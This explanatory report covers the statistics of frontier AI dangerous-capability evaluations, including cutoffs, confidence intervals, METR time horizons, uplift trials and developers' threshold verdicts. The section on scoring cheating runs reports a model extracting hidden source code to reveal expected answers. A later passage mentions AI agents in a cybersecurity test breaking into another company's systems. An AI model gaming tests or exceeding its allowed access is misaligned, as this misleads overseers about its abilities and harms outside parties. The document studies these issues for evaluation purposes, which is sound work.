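The chance of wrongly clearing a model grows when a developer tests for several capabilities. If a model is right at the limit on ten of them, and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests, allowing each 0.5% instead of 5%. With a limit of 5%, each test then needs 104 clean runs instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which considers the results together and can be less strict when several of them are strong.

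Whether a developer needs a correction depends on how it combines the tests. If a model passes by being shown to lack any one of the ten skills, a single wrong clearance can pass it wrongly, so the correction matters. If the model must clear all ten tests, one that is over the limit on any of them has at most a 5% chance of passing, even without a correction.

Safe models almost never pass under this stricter rule. A model with a true rate of 2% on every test has a 30% chance of passing each 59-run test, but only about a 1 in 150,000 chance of passing all ten. Real skills tend to be correlated, so the true odds would be better than that, but a developer using this rule still needs far more than 59 runs per test.

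*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and suggests reporting results both with and without them. This is good advice for a study that looks for harm, because the correction makes harm harder to find. In a rule-out test, the developer has to prove that the model is safe, so the same correction makes the verdict more cautious.

### A result that straddles the cutoff

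*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on the rules that Australian doctors have to follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein wanted to know whether the leading model scored measurably above or below a cutoff. High scores are good on this test, unlike on dangerous-capability tests, but the statistical problem is the same. The model passes if the whole 95% interval around its score is above the cutoff, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval crosses the cutoff, the result is undecided and the model has to be tested on more questions.

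GPT-6 Astra Pro scored highest, answering 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%). Its interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, includes the 95% cutoff, so the verdict is undecided. Epstein had set the cutoff at 90% before running any models, and raised it to 95% on 7 September after seeing results. He said an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He also disclosed that the project would continue if the verdict was "models fail", and that raising the cutoff made that verdict easier to reach.

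The interval also includes 90%, so the change did not affect the verdict. It would have if Epstein had used only the score, since 92.7% passes at 90% but fails at 95%.

Epstein estimates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would have to answer about 350 questions for the whole interval to fall below 95%. With the existing 137 questions, a model would need at least 136 correct answers to pass at that cutoff.

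The interval does not allow for mistakes in the answer key. Epstein found that one answer, on rheumatic fever, was out of date, and that 19 of the 28 models had been marked wrong for giving the current rule. If the key were wrong on two of the questions Astra Pro was marked right on, the verdict would change to a fail. Astra Pro's score is also the highest of 28, so it is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck. Because Epstein set no maximum number of questions, adding more and checking again would raise the error rate, as in the example with 59, 93 and 124 runs.

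### When the runs are not independent or the tasks are wrong

The formulas above assume that runs are independent. If an evaluator gives a model ten tries at each of six tasks, for 60 runs in total, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 runs count as about 11 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from just under 5% to roughly 24%.

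The same problem affects expert testing. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if the expert adapts each one to the previous answer. Kaur also found that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 left the rate of harmful answers unclear. The model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

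More runs won't help rule out a capability if the test tasks differ from the real danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help. They use substitutes instead, such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, and a bound from that test covers only questions of the same kind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Its score is a good guide to how it would do on other questions from that set. To draw conclusions about real attacks, the evaluator has to assume that the test is a good proxy for them, and a larger sample does not support that assumption.

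AISI's tests could have overstated or understated Mythos Preview's abilities. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Shah reported that the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

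Weak elicitation similarly limits a bound, because 299 clean runs with poor prompts show only what the model does with poor prompts. Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a full campaign by skilled testers succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, and two independent failures cut them by a factor of 81. If the rates were 90% and 85%, one failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A few campaigns that reliably separate dangerous models from acceptable ones can therefore be better evidence than hundreds of less discriminating runs.

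## Choices of metric, scoring and baseline that move the result

A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts at each task in a hacking test scores well below a cutoff of 20%. If the evaluator gives it ten independent attempts at each task and counts any success, its score rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, well above the cutoff. Choices about reliability, cheating and the comparison group can also reverse a verdict without any change to the model or the cutoff.

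### How many attempts to count

In this example the verdict changes at the fifth attempt, when the chance of at least one success rises from 18.5% to 22.6% and crosses the 20% cutoff. This problem arises when the cutoff comes from experts who each tried once but the model's score comes from its best of ten. The evaluator can avoid it by choosing the cutoff and the number of attempts together. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in ten about 89% of the time, so the equivalent cutoff for ten attempts is 89%, and a score of 40% is well below it.

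The conversion works only if attempts are independent, and they often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. METR runs each model six times per task. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would solve 98% of the tasks at least once in six runs. If the 50% chance applied only to the tasks it sometimes solved, the figure would be about 66%.

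A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others averages 5%. It would still score 5% after ten attempts at each task, so it would pass with one attempt or ten. Outsiders can tell whether a 5% average comes from this pattern only if the evaluator publishes the success rate for each task.

The better measure depends on the danger. Someone attacking a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't, so the chance of at least one success is closer to the real risk. The success rate of single attempts is more informative for laboratory work, because a novice may be unable to pick the one good answer out of ten, and following a bad one can waste weeks.

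### Time horizons and required reliability

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and the model usually takes much less. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

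p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/b), which is far shorter than h when the curve is shallow.

Wikipedia's *METR* lists a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If a developer set the cutoff at eight hours, the model would be above it at 50% reliability and far below it at 80%. The two horizons imply a slope b of about 0.53, which is so shallow that even requiring 60% reliability instead of 50% would cut the horizon to less than seven hours and put the model below the cutoff.

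METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis on 3 March 2026, after publishing those figures. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Sampling error alone would therefore leave it unclear whether the model's horizon exceeds an eight-hour threshold.

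For a danger threshold, the 50% horizon is the more cautious choice because it is longer, and it fits the case of an attacker who can retry. The 80% horizon is more useful for judging whether a company could leave research to a model unattended. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row with no retries, a model that is 80% reliable on each task will finish the project about 11% of the time, and one that is 50% reliable will finish it about 0.1% of the time. Even 80% may be too low for such work, but METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

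The human times are another source of error. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work in their day job. But METR averages only successful attempts, which probably lowers the times, since people who gave up might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would take Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to roughly 15 to 18. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, taking Opus 4.6 to as little as 5 hours or as much as 28.

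The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about the trend without knowing whether a particular model's horizon is above eight hours.

Equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems was almost flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that set its early-warning threshold at a tenth of the dangerous horizon would get far less warning if that horizon were 30 minutes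 than if it were 5 hours.

The kind of task also affects the result. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

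*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. Still, a threshold for automated AI research concerns work inside an AI company, so the internal figures measure that danger more directly. For hacking, where an attacker can usually check whether an attempt succeeded, the benchmark may be the better guide.

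### Whether cheating counts as success

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

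| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs could support all three possible verdicts, depending on how a developer treats cheating. Suppose the developer had set a cutoff of 60 hours and required the whole interval to be below it. The model would pass if the developer counted cheating runs as failures. If the developer discarded them, the result would be "not ruled out", and if it counted them as successes, the estimate would be far above the cutoff.

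Each rule involves a guess about what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting a cheating run as a success assumes the model could have solved the task properly, while counting it as a failure assumes it could not, which may be unfair to a model that just took the easiest route. Discarding the run assumes it was much like the others, and METR found that this left no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Google avoided a blanket rule with Gemini 3 Pro and counted the model's two shortcuts as successes only after experts had read the records. Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better still.

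The right way to score a run in which the model cheats depends on which ability the threshold covers. A run that fakes its result is a failure if the test is meant to measure AI research ability. But if the test is meant to measure hacking, finding and exploiting a bug in it is close to the dangerous ability itself, and counting that run as a failure would lower the model's score for showing some skill at hacking.

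METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged GPT-5.6 Sol below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because of other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That evidence was probably a better basis than the 11.3-hour figure, but a verdict that relies on the trend could miss a model that departs from it.

The scoring rule can also change which model looks more dangerous. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and about 13 hours when they counted as successes. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was either well behind it or slightly ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. Mythos Preview had reached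 at least 16 hours, but The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours with that task set unreliable.

### Ratios and differences in uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people by randomly assigning participants to work with or without it and comparing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect. For eight weeks, 77 novices used AI models and the internet, while 76 used the internet alone. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

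The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic put no number on the "meaningful" or "significant" help they describe, so a developer using this trial would have to choose its own cutoff. Two cutoffs that both sound reasonable lead to different verdicts on the same nine successes. If the developer wanted to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, it could not, because the rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If it wanted to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points, the models would pass, because the same counts put the upper limit on the rise at about 7 points.

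The ratio is so uncertain because so few people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it from 0.79 to 1.18 but would have changed the difference by less than 3 points.

The two measures can also conflict in the other direction. In the trial's cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The 13.5-point difference exceeds the 10-point cutoff, but the AI group's success rate was only about 1.25 times the internet group's.

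*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Absolute terms are right for measuring the final outcome. If a thousand people tried to cause a disaster, raising their chance of success from 1% to 4% would mean 30 more successes, while raising it from 55% to 69% would mean 140 more, even though the second increase is much smaller as a ratio.

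Ratios are more useful for a single step in a longer process, because the ratios for each step multiply. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 55% to 69%. The chance of completing all five roughly triples, from 5% to 16%. A developer who measured only one step would see an increase of about a quarter and might wrongly conclude that AI made little difference. Hong and colleagues saw no such multiplication in completion rates, but their AI group tended to get further through each task.

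A ratio without the underlying rates can describe very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. A ratio of 4.16 would mean a gain of 16 percentage points if the internet group had got 5% right, but 63 points if it had got 20% right.

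Odds ratios, such as the 4.7 in the study of written virus protocols that Musheno described, are even easier to misread. If 10% of people would have managed the task without AI, a ratio of 4.7 means that 34% manage it with AI, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% would have managed it without AI, the figure rises to 82%, only about 1.6 times as many. A developer with a cutoff of "three times as likely" would need to know the success rate without AI to tell whether the result crossed it.

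The result can also depend on which participants are counted. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. In that analysis, the difference in the cell-culture task just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). A determined attacker is probably more like someone who attended regularly. But if having AI affected who stayed, the regular attenders in the two groups may no longer be comparable, so the main analysis is safer for judging whether AI caused the difference.

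Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. A developer that tested only novices with AI would underestimate what a more skilled user could get from the same model.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Magic uses a cost ratio in its published cybersecurity threshold. A model meets this part of the threshold if it makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. A fall in cost from $10,000 to $1,000 would count, but a fall from $1 million to $150,000 would not, even though it could bring an attack within reach of many more people. Magic partly covers this gap with an absolute test, which a model meets if a talented undergraduate using it, with three months and $1 million of computing,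 would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

### The dispute over marginal risk

All of these trials need a baseline, the performance or level of risk that evaluators compare a result with. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an older AI model, Opus 4.6, as its baseline. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. A developer with a cutoff of 3 would then judge Fable 5 to be above it if the baseline was working without AI, but below it if the baseline was Opus 4.6.

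*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, while Amazon's cybersecurity threshold, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, requires help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Amazon's baseline rises whenever someone releases a better public tool, so a model over the threshold one year could be under it the next. Measuring the pace of AI progress also requires a baseline. For METR's estimate of a rough doubling, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the period from March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

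The dispute is mainly about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, 3% with the AI already available and 3.2% once a new model is out, and that a developer considers an increase of one percentage point too much. The new model fails if the baseline is a world without AI, because it brings the increase to 2.2 points, but passes if the baseline is the AI already available, because it adds only 0.2 points.

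*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports a warning from Alaga and Chen (2025) about a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk across the industry can grow without anyone noticing if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if each new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk, that risk can grow 2.6-fold after ten releases and 6.7-fold after twenty, even though every release passes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can help judge a particular release. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and it rejects the practice for successive releases of models that anyone can download.

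Defenders of marginal risk reply that a developer can control only the risk it adds. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also favors limits on added risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But it doesn't settle whether the baseline should include current AI systems or, if so, whether to count a company's own systems or only its competitors'. If companies also include the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

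The reply is strongest when people have already downloaded the existing model, because nobody can take it back. It is weaker when a competitor runs the model on its own servers, since the competitor could still restrict or withdraw it. The comparison also has to include safeguards. A competitor's model that refuses most dangerous requests provides less help than it is capable of, so a new model with weaker safeguards could add a lot of risk even if it were no more capable.

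This baseline also puts most of the burden on the first developer to reach a dangerous level, which has only weaker models to compare with and may fail. If it releases the model anyway, every company that follows can point to that release and pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered its rating of version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework because the company could justify deployment by comparing the added risk with competitors' models.

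A baseline without AI avoids the drift but is becoming harder to measure. Hong and colleagues had to block AI models on the internet group's devices and network, and 4 of the 76 people still reported using AI occasionally. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models. This avoids having to find people who never use AI, but the estimates become less reliable as the world changes. The method also has no such baseline for the risk of people losing control of an AI system, since that risk would not exist without AI.

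A developer can use more than one baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out to assess both how much risk the company's systems add to that from other developers' systems and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment limits the drift, because a company can't make its model look safer by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor. But the report's summary gives only one overall rating for each danger, such as "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons. A reader of the summary alone can't tell whether the rating would change with the baseline.

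## What developers conclude when a test is inconclusive

When a test result is near a threshold, it is often unclear whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete a certain cyberattack in at least 20% of attempts, and the model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 20. The observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

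When a test is inconclusive, the verdict depends on the burden of proof. Under a precautionary rule, the developer has to add safeguards unless the test rules out the danger, which by the usual 5% standard requires all 20 attempts to fail. Under a proof-of-danger rule, the developer has to add safeguards only if the test shows that the danger exists, which takes at least 8 successes. Three successes would therefore require safeguards under the first rule but not the second, as would any result from 1 to 7 successes. With 100 attempts, the rules would still give different verdicts for any result from 14 to 27 successes.

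The choice of rule also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. With only ten attempts, a developer under the precautionary rule could not clear the model even if every attempt failed, because a model with a 20% success rate fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Under the proof-of-danger rule, the same developer would need to act only if at least half the attempts succeeded, so running few tests makes it easier for the model to pass.

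The precautionary rule, like a wide safety margin, leads to more false alarms, though these are less burdensome when the developer has already built the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company by requiring it to apply stronger protections to any model that had reached a capability threshold or that it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

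In May 2025, Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4, releasing it with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined that the model needed them. Earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as theft by sophisticated non-state attackers.

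For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls, under a standard it had narrowed about a week earlier. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as a model.

A model would reach the capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, and reports from outside experts that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4 and left it at AI Safety Level 2.

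Anthropic published scores for both models in their system card, the safety assessment that accompanies a release. Several tests had two cutoffs. A score below the lower cutoff counted towards ruling the danger out, and a score above the higher one counted towards showing that it exists.

| Test | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (score with AI ÷ score without) | 2.8 | 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
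| Virology task 1 | 50% | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | 50% | 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

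Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was under the lower cutoff of 2.8, so on the number alone the model passed. Anthropic decided that the ratio was too close to the cutoff to rule the danger out. In effect it applied a safety margin, but did not specify how large a gap would have been enough.

The trial was also small enough that chance could have affected the result. Anthropic gave the internet group's score as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points describe the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% upper limit on the ratio is about 3.9 for Opus 4 and 2.6 for Sonnet 4. A developer who required the whole interval to be under 2.8 would then have reached the same verdicts as Anthropic. If the 13 points are instead a 95% margin of error on the group's average, Sonnet 4's upper limit is about 3.6, and that developer could not clear either model on the trial alone.

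Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that Anthropic could rule the danger out for Sonnet 4 or other models weaker than Opus 4. He pointed out that models already did substantially better than virology experts on some of the best available tests, and that Anthropic had to allow for whatever a realistic attacker could do to improve a model's performance. He did not see how the company could be confident with evidence this weak. He thought the doubt applied at least as much to other developers, and that Anthropic was more open about its reasoning than they were.

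The published scores partly support him. Sonnet 4 scored above the lower cutoff on both virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the higher cutoff, which is what a developer would need to show under a proof-of-danger rule. The ratio of 1.70 also came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

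Anthropic also had findings from Deloitte's experts, who judged Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 1.53 in the planning trial. This is decent evidence that Sonnet 4 was only slightly more dangerous than a model Anthropic had already cleared. But the pass for Sonnet 4 then depended on the earlier verdict on Sonnet 3.7 being right, and Sonnet 3.7 had outscored experts on a virology test.

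It was easier for Anthropic to be cautious with Opus 4 because it had prepared to be. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections whether or not it had shown they were necessary, partly to practice running them. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A developer with no safeguards ready would have had to either delay the release or find a reason to count 2.53 as a pass.

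### Astra before and after the Critical verdict

OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra in August 2026, but its safeguards were not ready. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, but it published no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was still testing the model before making a final decision.

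Without waiting for that decision, OpenAI applied the safeguards that a Critical verdict calls for during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right protections were in place.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the effects. All work on Astra now needed the company's strictest security, and a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to safer systems. OpenAI had already been monitoring training and tests in which its strongest models used tools, and from 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

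The verdict caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved in the incident, but the pause affected some of its training.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and attributed the change to more evidence and additional tests. The kind of evidence probably mattered more than the amount. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench involved known flaws, so a model could match it and still fall below the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The two new flaws Astra found during testing, and the attacks it built in the expert sessions, are much closer to what the threshold describes. One of those attacks could run commands on a computer as soon as someone opened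 a web file in the browser.

The September verdict came with permission to release the model, even though it sounds worse than the August one. By then OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

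Under a proof-of-danger rule, the framework would not have required the extra protections during the 25 days between the two announcements. OpenAI would have continued developing the model with safeguards meant for a less capable one. The precautionary rule slowed its work for a few weeks, and the precaution was justified in this case because the model turned out to be over the threshold.

### When models outgrow the tests

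A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer show whether they are below a threshold. One of Anthropic's virology tests uses the average expert score, 22.1%, as its cutoff, and even Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded it by the time the company assessed Opus 4. A saturated test can't support a pass verdict, but a high score doesn't prove danger either, so the developer has to find other evidence or apply the safeguards.

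Anthropic got an inconclusive result for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A model would reach the capability threshold if it could do the entire job of a junior remote researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic used a set of small research tasks with a cutoff of 0.6, low enough that it was confident any model scoring less was below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a score of 0.604.

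Opus 4.5 also exceeded most of the cutoffs in a second set of tasks, some by a wide margin. In one task, it had to speed up a program for training a small language model. The cutoff was a fourfold speed-up, and the model achieved a speed-up of more than sixteenfold. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold.

Anthropic's reason was that the tests consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher has to work coherently for weeks, communicate with colleagues and decide what is worth doing. A model that can't do the short tasks can't do the job, so a low score rules the capability out, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it. Anthropic stated the general principle that exceeding a cutoff of this kind means only that the test is no longer useful for ruling the capability out.

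The reasoning is sound, but it leaves a gap in the evidence for a pass. Anthropic filled the gap by surveying 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the heaviest users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, and none thought it could fully automate a junior researcher's job.

Anthropic would also treat the survey as evidence for a pass if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate was that it less than tripled productivity. Eight of the 18 could therefore have said that the model was over the threshold, and the survey could still have counted towards a pass. That seems far too lenient, since even four or five experienced users saying so would be a serious warning.

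The productivity result also depended on the choice of average. The median estimate, a 100% improvement (twice normal productivity), was under the cutoff, but the mean, a 220% improvement (3.2 times normal), was over it. The median is a reasonable choice for 18 guesses because one very high guess can pull up the mean. But a developer who had chosen the mean would have had to justify discounting another exceeded cutoff.

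Opus 4.5 also came close to a cutoff in biology. The threshold was substantial help to a state weapons programme, and in one test PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that it would be an important signal if the model doubled the experts' scores. Experts using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as experts with only the internet. If the Opus 4.5 group had averaged 68% instead of 67%, the ratio would have exceeded 2.

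Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 had not crossed this threshold, although the model's ratio was less than 2% below its cutoff and Anthropic said the result was less clear than it would have liked. Opus 4's ratio was further below its cutoff, at 10%, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the danger out.

There are reasons to treat the cases differently. Anthropic described the cutoff of 2 as highly conservative, and the protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical errors, any one of which would probably have made a protocol fail. Still, a reader could not have predicted both verdicts from the scores and cutoffs.

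Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the lower cutoff on all six of the company's computational biology tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again reported that the model had not crossed the biology threshold, citing an average of 6.6 critical errors in the protocol trial and experts who found the model fast and broad but rarely original. The model had also saturated most of the automated tests of AI research, so the verdict on research depended mainly on another staff survey. None of its 16 participants thought that three months of better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher.

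Other evidence was less reassuring. Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on one task with an experimental set of supporting software as with the standard set. Some participants also thought that sufficiently powerful tools would bring the model close to the threshold. Participants' answers to the survey question may therefore have depended on how good they imagined the tools would be.

Anthropic made the verdict matter less. Its policy required a model over the research threshold to have ASL-3 security, which the company's top models already had, and a report arguing that the risk from the model pursuing goals of its own was acceptable. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it would meet the requirements whether or not a model had crossed the threshold. This is the precautionary rule again, and it works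 well when the safeguard is a report, but halting development for every uncertain case would be much more expensive.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought the decision process was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5. Anthropic has since moved away from strict cutoffs. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

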